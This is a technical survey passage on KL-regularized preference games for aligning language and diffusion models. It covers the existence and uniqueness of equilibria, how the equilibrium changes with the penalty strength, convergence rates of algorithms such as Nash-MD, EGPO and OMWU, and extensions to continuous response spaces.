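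The table assumes finitely many responses and policies within the support of μ.

| Game | KL penalty | Equilibrium exists? | Unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player preference game | Both players | Yes | Yes |
| Two-response coordination game, uniform μ | Both players | Yes | Only if τ ≥ 1/2 |
| Judge with order effects, each player's own response first | Both players | Yes | Not always; yes after averaging both orders |
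| Preference models that differ by at most ε | Both players | Yes | Yes if τ ≥ ε/2; otherwise not always |
| Risk-averse players | Both players | Yes | Yes if the effect of risk is small relative to τ; otherwise not always |
| Three or more players, average two-way win rates | All players | Yes | Yes |
| Three or more players, judge compares the whole group | All players | Yes | Not always |
| Two-player preference game | First player only | Yes | First player's policy only |
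| Leader and follower with opposite payoffs, follower sees the answer | Both players | Yes | Yes |
| Same leader–follower game | One player or neither | Yes | Not always |

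## How the equilibrium changes with the size of the penalty

For each positive τ, the two-player preference game has one equilibrium policy, π_τ. When τ is large, π_τ stays close to the reference policy μ. As τ falls towards zero, π_τ approaches a maximal lottery, and μ affects only which maximal lottery that is. A smaller τ therefore gives a policy that is harder to beat but is more sensitive to errors in the preference model and takes longer to train.

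### Distance from the reference

The earlier limits on π_τ(y)/μ(y), exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ), apply at equilibrium, but the value of the game gives a more exact statement. When both players use π_τ, each earns 1/2 − τKL(π_τ||μ) before the credit for the opponent's penalty, and the best-response identity sets this equal to τ log Z*. Substituting for Z* in the formula gives

log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) = (P(y ≻ π_τ) − 1/2)/τ + KL(π_τ||μ).

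The last term is the same for every response, so only the margin against the equilibrium policy makes one response gain more than another.

The divergence itself has a simple limit, which Shani and colleagues prove in two lines. The equilibrium policy earns at least 1/2 against every opponent, including μ, so P(π_τ ≻ μ) − τKL(π_τ||μ) ≥ 1/2. Rearranging,

KL(π_τ||μ) ≤ (P(π_τ ≻ μ) − 1/2)/τ ≤ 1/(2τ).

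Together with the formula above, this raises the lower limit on π_τ(y)/μ(y) from exp(−1/τ) to exp(−1/(2τ)).

These limits are loose at the values of τ that trainers use. For their summarization models, Munos and colleagues tried τ between 0.005 and 0.02 and chose 0.008. At that value, the divergence can be as large as 62.5 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), and a single response can become exp(125) times as likely as under μ. If the reference gives each of the 30 tokens in a summary a probability of 1/8, the whole summary has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. A policy that always wrote that summary would have a divergence of 62.4 nats, which is within the limit. Using the actual win rate against μ hardly tightens the limit on divergence. With a larger language model as judge, their game-trained models beat the reference in 94 to 99 per cent of comparisons, and an equilibrium with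 a win rate of 94 per cent could still have a divergence of 55 nats.

Lowering τ never brings the equilibrium closer to μ. Let τ₁ < τ₂, and let K₁ and K₂ be the divergences of the corresponding equilibrium policies from μ. In its own game, each policy has a payoff of at least 1/2 against the other. The two win rates sum to 1, so adding these inequalities gives (τ₂ − τ₁)(K₁ − K₂) ≥ 0, and therefore K₁ ≥ K₂.

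As τ grows, both limits on π_τ(y)/μ(y) approach 1, so π_τ approaches μ. At τ = 10, for instance, every probability is between 0.95 and 1.11 times its reference value. For large τ, the equilibrium is approximately

π_τ(y) ≈ μ(y)[1 + (P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2)/τ].

Only comparisons with the reference policy μ appear here, so a trainer using a large τ would get almost the same policy by training against μ as a fixed opponent, even if the preferences contain cycles.

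### The limit as the penalty vanishes

Suppose first that μ gives every response positive probability, and let σ be any maximal lottery. Because π_τ is an equilibrium policy of the regularized game,

P(π_τ ≻ σ) ≥ 1/2 + τKL(π_τ||μ) − τKL(σ||μ).

Because σ is a maximal lottery, P(π_τ ≻ σ) is at most 1/2. Therefore

KL(π_τ||μ) ≤ KL(σ||μ) for every τ and every maximal lottery σ.

As τ goes to zero, some sequence of equilibrium policies π_τ converges to a limit π₀, because the set of policies is compact. Against any opponent π', the equilibrium policy wins at least 1/2 − τKL(π'||μ) of its comparisons. With finitely many responses, KL(π'||μ) is bounded, so π₀ wins at least half its comparisons with every opponent and is therefore a maximal lottery. By the inequality above, no maximal lottery is closer to μ. Only one can be closest, because the set of maximal lotteries is convex and the divergence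 is strictly convex. Every convergent sequence therefore has the same limit, so π_τ converges to the maximal lottery with the smallest KL divergence from μ.

Two of the earlier games show how the equilibrium changes with τ. In the first, a and b tie, each beats c with probability 0.9, and μ is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). At equilibrium, a is three times as likely as b for every τ, and the ratio of c's probability to the combined probability of a and b is 0.25 × exp(−0.4/τ). The second is the four-response game without ties, with a uniform μ.

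| τ | a and b tie, c loses | Four responses, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250) |
| 0.1 | (0.747, 0.249, 0.005) | (0.185, 0.343, 0.270, 0.202) |
| 0.01 | (0.750, 0.250, 0.000) | (0.265, 0.426, 0.187, 0.122) |
| Limit at zero | (0.750, 0.250, 0) | (0.294, 0.412, 0.176, 0.118) |

In the four-response game, the probability of a first falls and then rises as τ shrinks. Response a does worst against the uniform reference, mostly because d beats it 70 per cent of the time, so its probability is below its reference value at a moderate penalty. As τ shrinks further, the probability of d falls and that of a rises again. The divergence from μ rises throughout, from 0 to 0.103 at the limit.

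If μ excludes some responses, the proof applies to the game among the remaining responses, and the limit may lose to an excluded response. This can happen even when a maximal lottery of the full game uses only responses that μ includes. Suppose a and b tie, b beats c with probability 0.6, and c beats a with probability 0.9. Always answering b is a maximal lottery, but if μ is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the equilibrium equals μ for every τ and wins only 35 per cent of its comparisons with c.

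A trainer who stops at a positive τ can calculate how much the penalty might cost. Against an opponent that always gives y, the equilibrium policy wins at least

1/2 − τ log(1/μ(y))

of its comparisons. With a uniform reference over n responses, the shortfall is at most τ log n, or 0.07 for a thousand responses at τ = 0.01. For the 30-token summary at τ = 0.008, the possible shortfall is 0.5, so the guaranteed win rate is practically zero. A small τ therefore does not by itself make the equilibrium nearly unbeatable when individual responses are very improbable under the reference.

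### Selection with and without a penalty

When the reference μ is uniform over n responses, KL(π||μ) = log n − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the entropy of π. The maximal lottery closest to μ is then the one with the greatest entropy, or roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly. Training without a penalty can lead to the same policy. Chen and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), which raises or lowers the log probability of each response in proportion to that response's margin against a forecast of the opponent's next policy. OMWU can converge only to the equilibrium closest to its starting policy, which is the maximum-entropy equilibrium if it starts from the uniform policy.

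This result depends on the condition that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Then every maximal lottery ties with every response. Each update therefore changes the KL divergence from every maximal lottery to the current policy by the same amount, so the maximal lottery closest to the starting policy remains the closest throughout training. The four-response game meets the condition, so both routes lead to (0.294, 0.412, 0.176, 0.118).

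The game with two tied responses and a loser does not meet this condition, because no maximal lottery uses c. The methods still agree here, because a and b have equal margins against every opponent and so stay in the ratio 3 to 1. They can disagree when the tied responses beat c by different amounts. Suppose a beats c with probability 0.9, b beats c with probability 0.6, and the reference and starting policy are uniform. As the penalty vanishes, the regularized equilibrium approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0). Unpenalized training in very small steps instead ends near (0.61, 0.39, 0), because a gains more than b while c is still in use. The final probabilities of a and b then depend on the course of training, not just on which maximal lottery is closest to the start.

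### Errors in the preferences and near-ties

Preference models have errors, so a trainer also needs to know how much an error can move the equilibrium. Suppose two preference functions P and Q differ by at most δ on every pair, and let π₁ and π₂ be the corresponding equilibrium policies for the same μ and τ. The cancellation argument from the uniqueness proof now leaves one term:

τ[KL(π₁||π₂) + KL(π₂||π₁)] = Σ (π₁(y) − π₂(y))(P(y ≻ π₂) − Q(y ≻ π₂)).

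Let D be the sum of the absolute differences |π₁(y) − π₂(y)|. The right-hand side is at most δD and, by Pinsker's inequality, the left-hand side is at least τD². Hence

D ≤ δ/τ.

The probability of any set of responses can change by at most half of D, which is no more than 0.1 when δ = 0.02 and τ = 0.1. The bound on D is reasonably tight. With two responses and a uniform reference, breaking a tie by a small δ gives a D of about δ/(2τ), half of what the bound allows. But D can never exceed 2, so the bound is useful only when δ is below 2τ. At τ = 0.008, every preference must be accurate to within 0.016 for the bound to be useful.

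No such bound exists without a penalty. In the four-response game, raising the probability that d beats a from 69 to 71 per cent moves the maximal lottery by about 0.84 in D. At τ = 0.1, the same change moves the equilibrium by at most 0.2.

A near-tie shows what happens when τ and the margins are both small. In the game where a and b tie and c loses, suppose b instead beats a with probability 0.51, a margin of ε = 0.01. Once c has negligible probability, the equilibrium ratio of a's probability to b's is about 3 exp(−ε/τ).

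| τ | Ratio of a to b |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.008 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.00014 |

If a and b tie exactly, the ratio is 3 at every τ. A margin of 0.01 in b's favor makes b a Condorcet winner, so the ratio tends to zero as τ does. When τ is much larger than the margin, a and b keep roughly their reference proportions, but when it is much smaller, nearly all the probability goes to b, even though almost half of people prefer a.

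Measuring such margins takes a lot of data. After 2,500 independent comparisons of a with b, the standard error of the estimated win rate is still 0.01. A trainer who sets τ to 0.001 may get a policy that always answers a or one that always answers b, depending on sampling error. The limit result is therefore of little help in predicting what policy a trained preference model and a tiny τ will produce. The bound can be used to predict the policy only when the largest error in the preferences is small relative to τ.

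### How quickly algorithms reach the equilibrium

With a unique equilibrium, an algorithm's progress has a single measure, the divergence between π_τ and the current policy. Nash-MD, the algorithm by Munos and colleagues, uses it as follows. In each step, the method first forms a geometric mixture ν of the current policy π_t and the reference,

ν(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size and ∝ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then raises the probability of responses that do well against the mixture:

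π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ν(y) exp(ηP(y ≻ ν)).

The convergence proof shows that

KL(π_τ||π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)KL(π_τ||π_t) + 2η².

The factor 1 − ητ comes from mixing in the reference. The proof also has a term η(1/2 − V(π_τ, ν)), where V is the regularized payoff. We can drop this term because V(π_τ, ν) is at least 1/2 for every opponent ν, so the term is never positive. The same reasoning holds for any equilibrium policy, so if there were two, the sequence would have to converge to both, which is impossible. Shani and colleagues use this argument to prove uniqueness for their algorithm, MTPO.

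With a fixed step size η, the bound on the divergence never falls below 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step size over time, using η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t, which gives the earlier bound of 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 12.5 million at τ = 0.008. The summarization experiments used 10,000 steps, after which the bound at τ = 0.008 is 12.5 nats. The theorem does not apply to the gradient-based approximation those experiments ran, so this figure shows only that the theoretical guarantee is weak at that setting.

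EGPO, the method by Zhou and colleagues, improves the dependence on T. Each update takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy. With exact win rates and a fixed step size η, the divergence from π_τ after T updates is at most proportional to (1 − ητ)^T. However, η can be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1) for n responses. With a thousand responses and τ = 0.01, the bound takes about 140,000 updates to halve.

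If the estimated win rates have noise of variance up to σ², the bound includes an extra term of 4σ² log(3n)/τ, which grows as τ shrinks and is not reduced by further training. For n = 1,000 and σ² = 0.01, this term is 3.2 nats at τ = 0.1 and 32 nats at τ = 0.01. The second value makes the bound useless, because the divergence from any policy to a uniform starting policy over 1,000 responses is at most 6.9 nats.

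Zhou and colleagues also use the regularized game to approximate a maximal lottery. They measure the error by the duality gap, which is twice the difference between 1/2 and a policy's worst win rate. With a uniform reference and τ = ε/(4 log n), the penalty contributes at most ε/2 to the gap, which leaves ε/2 for the training error. The number of updates needed then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. In their simulations with exact win rates, EGPO had its largest advantage over other methods at τ = 0.01, the hardest setting. Nash-MD with a fixed step size levelled off at a larger error.

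### Moving the reference or dropping the penalty

A trainer who wants a maximal lottery can keep τ moderate and move the reference instead. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an earlier method called COMAL that works this way: it solves a regularized game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. The deviation identity shows why this helps. If σ is a maximal lottery within the support of the reference, μ_k is the reference in round k and μ_{k+1} is the equilibrium of that round, then

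KL(σ||μ_{k+1}) ≤ KL(σ||μ_k) − KL(μ_{k+1}||μ_k).

Every round that changes the reference therefore brings it closer to every such maximal lottery, whatever the value of τ. Progress may be slow if τ is large. In the three-response cycle with μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and τ = 0.5, the first round reduces the divergence only from 0.145 to 0.141. The final policy is also no longer penalized for moving away from the original model, and some trainers want to keep that penalty.

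Tiapkin and colleagues keep the original reference μ and add the previous round's policy as a second, temporary reference. The penalty in each round is τKL(π||μ) plus (τ/η) times the divergence from that policy. This is equivalent to a single penalty with weight τ(1 + 1/η) around a geometric mixture of the two references, so each round is a more strongly regularized game than the original. The target is still π_τ. Its divergence from the current policy falls by a factor of at least 1 + η/2 per round, up to an error of 2e/τ², where e measures how inexactly the algorithm solves each round. A smaller η makes each round easier to solve but increases the number of rounds.

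The second penalty addresses a problem with plain self-play, in which a policy follows its own payoff gradient against itself. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that plain self-play converges for parameterized policies if τ is large enough, but leave open whether this condition is necessary. In a synthetic game with randomly drawn contexts, Nash Prox, the practical version of their method, had a lower error over 25 random seeds than Nash-MD, EGPO, Online IPO and Online DPO, with the second penalty weighted ten times as heavily as the first. The baselines' errors did not fall steadily. On a Gemma language model, Nash Prox won 56 per cent of comparisons with Online IPO and 53 per cent with Online DPO. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of that test because each configuration would have taken about a thousand GPU-hours.

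OMWU drops the penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase, its divergence from the selected maximal lottery shrinks exponentially. The number of updates needed for a duality gap of ε then grows only with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for EGPO. The guarantee weakens when some responses are rare, rather than when τ is small, because the exponential rate is proportional to the cube of the smallest probability in the limiting policy. With a thousand responses, that probability is at most 0.001 and its cube at most one billionth. Chen and colleagues believe their rate is not the best possible, but they cite a proof that methods of this type can converge arbitrarily slowly even in games with two actions.

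Chen and colleagues tested OMWU on random preference tables, with 10 responses when the policy was stored as a list of probabilities and 100 when it was a small neural network. In the ten-response games, OMWU's duality gap kept falling exponentially, while the gaps of methods with a penalty of τ = 0.001 levelled off at a value related to τ. In these games, with a uniform reference, the equilibrium at that τ has a duality gap of at most 0.005, so OMWU's advantage matters mainly to a trainer who needs a smaller gap than that. Three methods that must solve an inner optimization problem at every update failed to converge with ten inner steps. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test OMWU on a language model.

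## Infinite and continuous response spaces

With finitely many responses, the set of policies is compact, meaning that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. The existence proofs depend on compactness, which can fail when there are infinitely many responses. For example, a sequence of policies can shift probability to ever longer texts, or concentrate it on an ever smaller set of images, without any subsequence converging to a policy.

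Text without a length limit forms a countably infinite space, meaning that the responses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Researchers usually treat images and sounds as lists of real numbers, which form a continuous space. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that the finite theory is of little use. For 512-by-512 colour images with 256 levels per channel, log n is about 4.4 million, where n is the number of possible images. With a uniform reference, the finite theory guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2 − τ log n, which is negative even at τ = 0.000001.

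In a continuous space, a single response usually has probability zero under the reference policy μ, so the formulas need densities. The density f(y) of a policy π is the factor by which π raises or lowers the probability that μ gives to responses near y. For text, it is simply π(y)/μ(y). The sum in the KL divergence becomes an integral:

KL(π||μ) = ∫ f(y) log f(y) dμ(y).

### Games without an equilibrium

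Suppose that the longer of two texts always wins and that texts of equal length tie. For any policy, there is some length N that its texts reach less than 1 per cent of the time. An opponent who always writes N tokens beats the policy at least 99 per cent of the time, and one who writes long enough texts beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. Every policy's worst-case win rate is therefore 0. The max-min is 0 and the min-max is 1, so the game has no equilibrium.

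A much weaker preference for length has the same effect. If the longer text wins only 51 per cent of the time, the max-min is 0.49 and the min-max is 0.51. Capping the length at 1,000 tokens restores an equilibrium, but both players then always write 1,000 tokens, so the cap alone determines the policy.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when the max-min and min-max values are equal. One example is a Bradley–Terry model in which the score rises with length towards a limit that no text reaches. A policy that always writes a very long text loses at most slightly more than half of its comparisons with any opponent, so both values are 1/2. But every policy loses more than half of its comparisons with some sufficiently long text, so no policy guarantees 1/2 and no equilibrium exists.

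### Compact spaces and continuous preferences

Glicksberg proved in 1952 that two conditions rule out such cases. A game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium if each player's strategy set is non-empty and compact and the payoffs are continuous (as stated in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, Martin and Sandholm, 2022). In a preference game the pure strategies are the responses, so an equilibrium exists if Y is compact and P(y ≻ y') varies continuously with both responses.

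On a compact space, every sequence of policies has a subsequence along which the average of every continuous function converges to its average under some limiting policy. If P is continuous, the payoff also converges along this subsequence, and the argument for finite response spaces still works. The theorem covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1 if the preference model is a neural network with a continuous output. It does not cover text of unlimited length, because the set of possible texts is infinite and discrete, so it is not compact.

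Some versions of the theorem require less than continuity. Balandat, Krichene and colleagues (2016), in *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria*, quote one, also by Glicksberg, that requires only a semicontinuous payoff. In preference games, semicontinuity is no weaker than continuity, because if P can jump only upwards at a limit, antisymmetry means that it can also jump only downwards, so it cannot jump at all. A theorem by Gover (2020), in *Duality Theorems and Vector Measures in Optimal Transportation Theory*, is more useful because it requires the payoff to be continuous in one player's choice while the other's stays fixed. Antisymmetry then gives the same property for the other player.

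A compact response space is not enough if the preference is discontinuous. Suppose the responses are images that differ only in brightness, from 0 to 1. The brighter image always wins, except that a completely white image (brightness 1) loses to all others. The space is compact, but an opponent can beat any given policy almost every time by picking a brightness just below 1, so the max-min is again 0 and the min-max is 1.

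The classic example of this kind comes from Sion and Wolfe's 1957 paper *On a Game Without a Value*. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The first player loses 1 if the second player's number is higher by less than 1/2, gets 0 if the numbers are equal or the second is higher by exactly 1/2, and wins 1 otherwise. The first player can guarantee an average of 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The second player can hold that average to at most 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Neither can guarantee a better result, so a gap of 2/21 remains.

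This is not yet a preference game, because the two players have different roles. It becomes one if each response consists of two numbers, one for each role. With K for the first player's payoff in the original game, set

P((x, z) ≻ (x', z')) = 1/2 + ¼[K(x, z') − K(x', z)].

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the bracket, so P is antisymmetric. The max-min is 10/21 and the min-max is 11/21, so the game has no equilibrium, even though its response space is a square and P jumps only along a few lines.

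### How the penalty restores existence

The KL penalty removes the need for both of Glicksberg's conditions. The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium for any probability distribution μ on any response space and any measurable, antisymmetric preference function P. Measurability is a technical condition that ensures the averages of P exist. The proof uses no notion of distance between responses.

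Players may use only policies with finite KL divergence from μ. On an infinite space, this is stricter than staying within the support of μ. If μ gives the nth text probability 2⁻ⁿ and π gives it a probability proportional to 1/n², both policies give every text positive probability, but KL(π||μ) is infinite. If μ is continuous, a policy that always produces the same image also has infinite divergence, so every permitted policy randomizes.

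As in the finite case, the best response to an opponent π' has density exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, where r(y) = P(y ≻ π') and Z is now the integral of exp(r(y)/τ) under μ. Kang proves this formula for response spaces that may be infinite. The density still lies between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ). Let C be the set of policies whose densities stay within these bounds. Every best response belongs to C, so neither player loses anything by choosing from C.

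C is convex, because a mixture of two densities within the bounds is also within them. It is also compact under weak convergence, in which a sequence of policies converges if the average of every bounded measurable function converges. By the Dunford–Pettis theorem, a sequence of policies has a weakly convergent subsequence if none of them can put much probability on a set to which μ gives very little. Policies in C meet this condition because they give a set A at most exp(1/τ) × μ(A). For example, if a text drawn from μ exceeds some length with probability δ, a text drawn from any policy in C exceeds it with probability at most δ exp(1/τ), so a sequence of policies in C cannot move a fixed share of its probability to ever longer texts. Limits also stay in C, because the probability of every set A remains between exp(−1/τ)μ(A) and exp(1/τ)μ(A).

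The payoff must still meet Sion's conditions on C. With the opponent fixed, the preference term is the average of the bounded function r, so it is weakly continuous. The penalty is only semicontinuous. For example, suppose μ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and take policies whose density alternates between 1.5 and 0.5 on ever finer stripes. These policies converge weakly to μ, because the average of any bounded function under them approaches its average under μ. Each policy has a divergence of 0.131, but the limit has a divergence of 0, so the first player's payoff jumps up at the limit. Upper semicontinuity permits this. The payoff cannot jump down, because KL is convex and is continuous on C under the stronger form of convergence in which the average absolute difference between densities goes to zero.

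Sion's theorem implies that the max-min and min-max values are equal, and compactness implies that some policies attain them. The symmetry argument from the finite case then shows that the value is 1/2 and that some policy π* in C is a best reply to itself among policies in C. The best reply to π* among all permitted policies also lies in C, so no permitted policy does better against π* than π* itself.

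The fixed-point proof also extends to infinite response spaces, with Schauder's theorem replacing Brouwer's. Schauder's theorem applies if the best-response map is continuous and sends C into a norm-compact set. Both conditions hold because averaging a bounded P over the opponent's policy smooths out fine oscillations in that policy, so the win rates r converge strongly when the opponent's policies converge weakly. As with finitely many responses, the proof does not require the game to be constant-sum.

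The limits on the density are essential. Gover states a minimax theorem for every bounded measurable payoff, provided one player uses only policies with a density relative to some fixed measure. The brightness game is a counterexample. A player restricted to densities relative to the uniform distribution can still concentrate arbitrarily narrowly just below 1, so the max-min stays at 0 and the min-max at 1. The theorem holds if the densities also have a common upper limit, which the KL penalty provides automatically.

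Unpenalized equilibria need not have such a limit even when the payoff is continuous. Balandat and colleagues describe a game in which two players choose numbers s and s' from 0 to 1 and the first receives

(1 + s)(1 + s')(1 − ss')/(1 + ss')².

In the only equilibrium, both players use a density of about 0.637/((1 + s)√s), which grows without limit as s approaches 0. Payoffs in this game range from 0 to 2, so with a KL penalty and a uniform reference, no equilibrium density could exceed exp(2/τ).

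### Uniqueness and responses of probability zero

The uniqueness proofs subtract one divergence from another, which would be meaningless if both were infinite. Equilibrium policies, however, are best responses, so they belong to C, and the ratio of any two of their densities lies between exp(−2/τ) and exp(2/τ). The divergence between them is therefore at most 2/τ. Because every term is finite, the deviation identity rules out a second equilibrium policy, as it did for finitely many responses. The midpoint proof also carries over, because strict convexity holds for integrals too, and covers equilibria in which the players use different policies.

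On a continuous space, changing every comparison that involves one particular response leaves the penalized game's payoffs the same, because every permitted policy gives that response probability zero. In the brightness game, if the white image beat all others instead of losing to them, it would be a Condorcet winner, and always producing it would be an equilibrium without the penalty. The penalized equilibrium is the same in both versions for every τ. Even when a single image is the best one, the penalized equilibrium gives it probability zero, though it can assign high probability to a region around it.

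### Published results for continuous games

Theorems similar to this one exist for entropy-regularized games, usually under stronger assumptions. On a space of finite volume, entropy regularization is again a KL penalty with a uniform reference, up to a constant.

In *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2021) assume that each player chooses from a compact manifold without boundary, such as a sphere, and that the loss is smooth. They represent each player's policy by a cloud of particles, where each particle is one possible choice. The particles follow the gradient of the payoff against the other player's cloud, with some random noise. The mean-field analysis treats each cloud as having infinitely many particles. They prove that if this process converges, its limit is the only solution of the exponential best-response equations, but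 they don't prove that it converges.

Cai, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm*, prove convergence for players who can choose any point in d-dimensional space. They assume that the payoff is strongly convex in the minimizing player's choice and strongly concave in the maximizing player's, each with a constant α, and that its second derivatives do not exceed a constant L. The duality gap then falls at least as fast as exp(−2αt), where t is training time, and they derive the equilibrium's uniqueness from this convergence.

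A preference game regularized only by entropy cannot meet these conditions. Preferences lie between 0 and 1, so exp(r/τ) is at least 1 everywhere and its integral over the whole space is infinite. No best response exists, because a player can always gain by spreading its distribution out further. A KL penalty with a Gaussian reference solves this. If the reference has variance σ² in every direction, the part of the penalty that contains log μ adds a quadratic term with curvature τ/σ² to the payoff. The theorem then applies if P is smooth enough and its curvature in each response stays below τ/σ². With τ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the second derivatives of P in each response would have to stay below 0.1.

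| Result | Responses | Payoff | Penalty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glicksberg | Compact space | Continuous | None | An equilibrium exists |
| Gover | Compact metric space | Bounded, continuous in one player's choice | None | Max-min equals min-max |
| Domingo-Enrich and colleagues | Compact manifold without boundary | Smooth | Entropy | Best-response equations have one solution |
| Cai and colleagues | All of d-dimensional space | Smooth, strongly convex and strongly concave | Entropy | Exactly one equilibrium |
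| Proof by density limits | Any | Any measurable preference function | KL from a probability distribution | Exactly one equilibrium |

Under the stronger assumptions, an algorithm can approximate the equilibrium using a set of particles. Cai and colleagues show that 270dL⁴/(εα⁴) particles are enough to bring the distribution of a randomly chosen particle within a KL divergence of ε of the equilibrium. With d = 1,000, L = α and ε = 0.1, this is 2.7 million particles. If L is ten times α, the number is 10,000 times larger. The proof by density limits does not give a method for finding the equilibrium.

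### When the higher-ranked response always wins

A short calculation gives an exact equilibrium for a continuous game in which people agree on a ranking of all responses and the higher-ranked response always wins. Let u be the fraction of the reference μ's probability that lies below a given response, so that the top 1 per cent starts at u = 0.99. If no single rank has positive probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under μ, whatever the responses are.

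Let F(u) be the equilibrium probability of a rank of at most u. This is also the probability that a response of rank u beats the equilibrium policy, so the best-response formula becomes

F'(u) = exp(F(u)/τ)/Z.

Dividing by the exponential and integrating from 0 gives τ(1 − exp(−F(u)/τ)) = u/Z. Since F(1) = 1, 1/Z must equal τ(1 − exp(−1/τ)), and therefore

F(u) = −τ log(1 − u(1 − exp(−1/τ))).

Setting F(u) to 1/2 shows that half of the equilibrium policy's probability lies in the top 1/(1 + exp(1/(2τ))) fraction of the reference distribution. The equilibrium policy beats the reference with probability 1/(1 − exp(−1/τ)) − τ, and its KL divergence from the reference is 1/(2τ) + log τ + log(1 − exp(−1/τ)).

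| τ | Share of the reference that holds half the equilibrium's probability | Win rate against the reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Top 27% | 66% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | Top 0.67% | 90% | 2.70 |
| 0.05 | Top 0.0045% | 95% | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | Top 2 × 10⁻²⁰% | 99% | 45.4 |

At τ = 0.1, the density is about 2,200 at the top of the ranking and 0.1 at the bottom. Their ratio, exp(1/τ) or about 22,000, is the largest the best-response formula allows.

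The value of τ also determines how hard it is to find good responses by sampling. At τ = 0.1, about one draw in 150 from the reference falls in the top 0.67 per cent. At τ = 0.01, no feasible number of draws would produce any response from the region that holds half of the equilibrium's probability. The equilibrium still exists and is unique, but a trainer could not estimate it by reweighting samples from the reference.

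### The limit of a vanishing penalty

In a finite game, the equilibrium policy π_τ approaches a maximal lottery as τ goes to zero, but an infinite game may have no maximal lottery. For any fixed rank u below 1, the probability F(u) of responses ranked at or below u is approximately −τ log(1 − u) when τ is small, so it goes to zero with τ. The probability therefore concentrates near the top of the ranking, and if no response has the top rank, π_τ does not converge to any policy.

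The game in which longer texts win illustrates the escape. Suppose that each token in a text from the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so that texts average 100 tokens. The formula for F is then a close approximation, and it gives an equilibrium length that is almost uniform between 0 and 100/τ tokens. The probability that a text has at most 1,000 tokens is about 93 per cent at τ = 0.1, 10 per cent at τ = 0.01 and 1 per cent at τ = 0.001. Each of these policies is the unique equilibrium of its own game, but the policies do not converge to any policy as τ approaches 0.

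For other reference policies, the escape follows from the best-response formula. Suppose that texts of up to N tokens kept a total probability of at least c, however small τ became. Some length n in that range would then have a probability of at least c/N. A text of N + 1 tokens beats texts of length n, which only tie with each other, so its win rate exceeds theirs by at least c/(2N). By the formula, the probability of length N + 1 would be at least exp(c/(2Nτ)) times that of length n, multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities under μ. As τ shrinks, the exponential grows without limit, so the probability of length N + 1 would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

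Whether a game behaves in this way depends on the equilibria's divergence from μ. Suppose some policy σ has finite divergence from μ and wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy of finite divergence. Then the inequality from the finite case, KL(π_τ||μ) ≤ KL(σ||μ), still holds. Policies whose divergence stays below a fixed bound cannot put much probability on sets to which μ gives very little, so they form a weakly compact set. The equilibria therefore converge weakly to the policy with the smallest divergence from μ among all policies that satisfy the conditions on σ. If no policy satisfies them, the divergence of π_τ from μ grows without bound.

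It also grows without limit in the brightness game, whichever way the comparisons with the white image go. The equilibria for positive τ are the same whether white beats everything or loses to everything. In both cases they approach the policy that always produces white, in the weaker sense that averages of continuous functions converge, even though that policy is the worst possible choice when white loses to everything.

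Continuity of P rules out this kind of failure. Suppose Y is compact, P is continuous and μ gives positive probability to every nonempty open subset of Y. Against an opponent who plays μ restricted to such a subset A, the equilibrium policy wins with probability at least 1/2 − τ log(1/μ(A)). For fixed A, this bound tends to 1/2 as τ goes to zero. Shrinking A around any single response then shows that every limit of the equilibrium policies wins against that response with probability at least 1/2.

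How small τ must be depends on how much of the space a small region fills. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues give an explicit condition for their smooth games. Suppose that payoffs span a range of 1, that changing a response by a distance δ changes the payoff by at most δ, and that the target is an equilibrium in which the two players' possible gains from switching add up to at most 0.1. The condition then depends on the volume of a ball of radius 0.05. If the ball fills a thousandth of the space, τ can be at most about 0.0024. In 100 dimensions, the ball might fill only 0.05¹⁰⁰ of the space, which lowers the limit to about 0.00008. The logarithm of the volume replaces the log n in the finite bound, so the required τ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

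### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train such models with the regularized preference game, where the responses are images and μ is the pretrained model. They refer to "the unique Nash policy" but do not prove that it exists. They derive their training updates with sums over denoising trajectories, as if there were only countably many.

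In the experiments, five scoring models rank eight images for each prompt, and the images with the best and worst average ranks form a training pair. Let P be the share of scoring models that prefer one image to another. If no scores are tied, an image's average rank is 8 minus 7 times its average win rate against the other seven images, so the ranking estimates the quantity that the game requires. But this P is measurable and not continuous, because it jumps by 0.2 wherever a scoring model's preference between two images switches. The proof by density limits covers this case, whereas Glicksberg's theorem might not.

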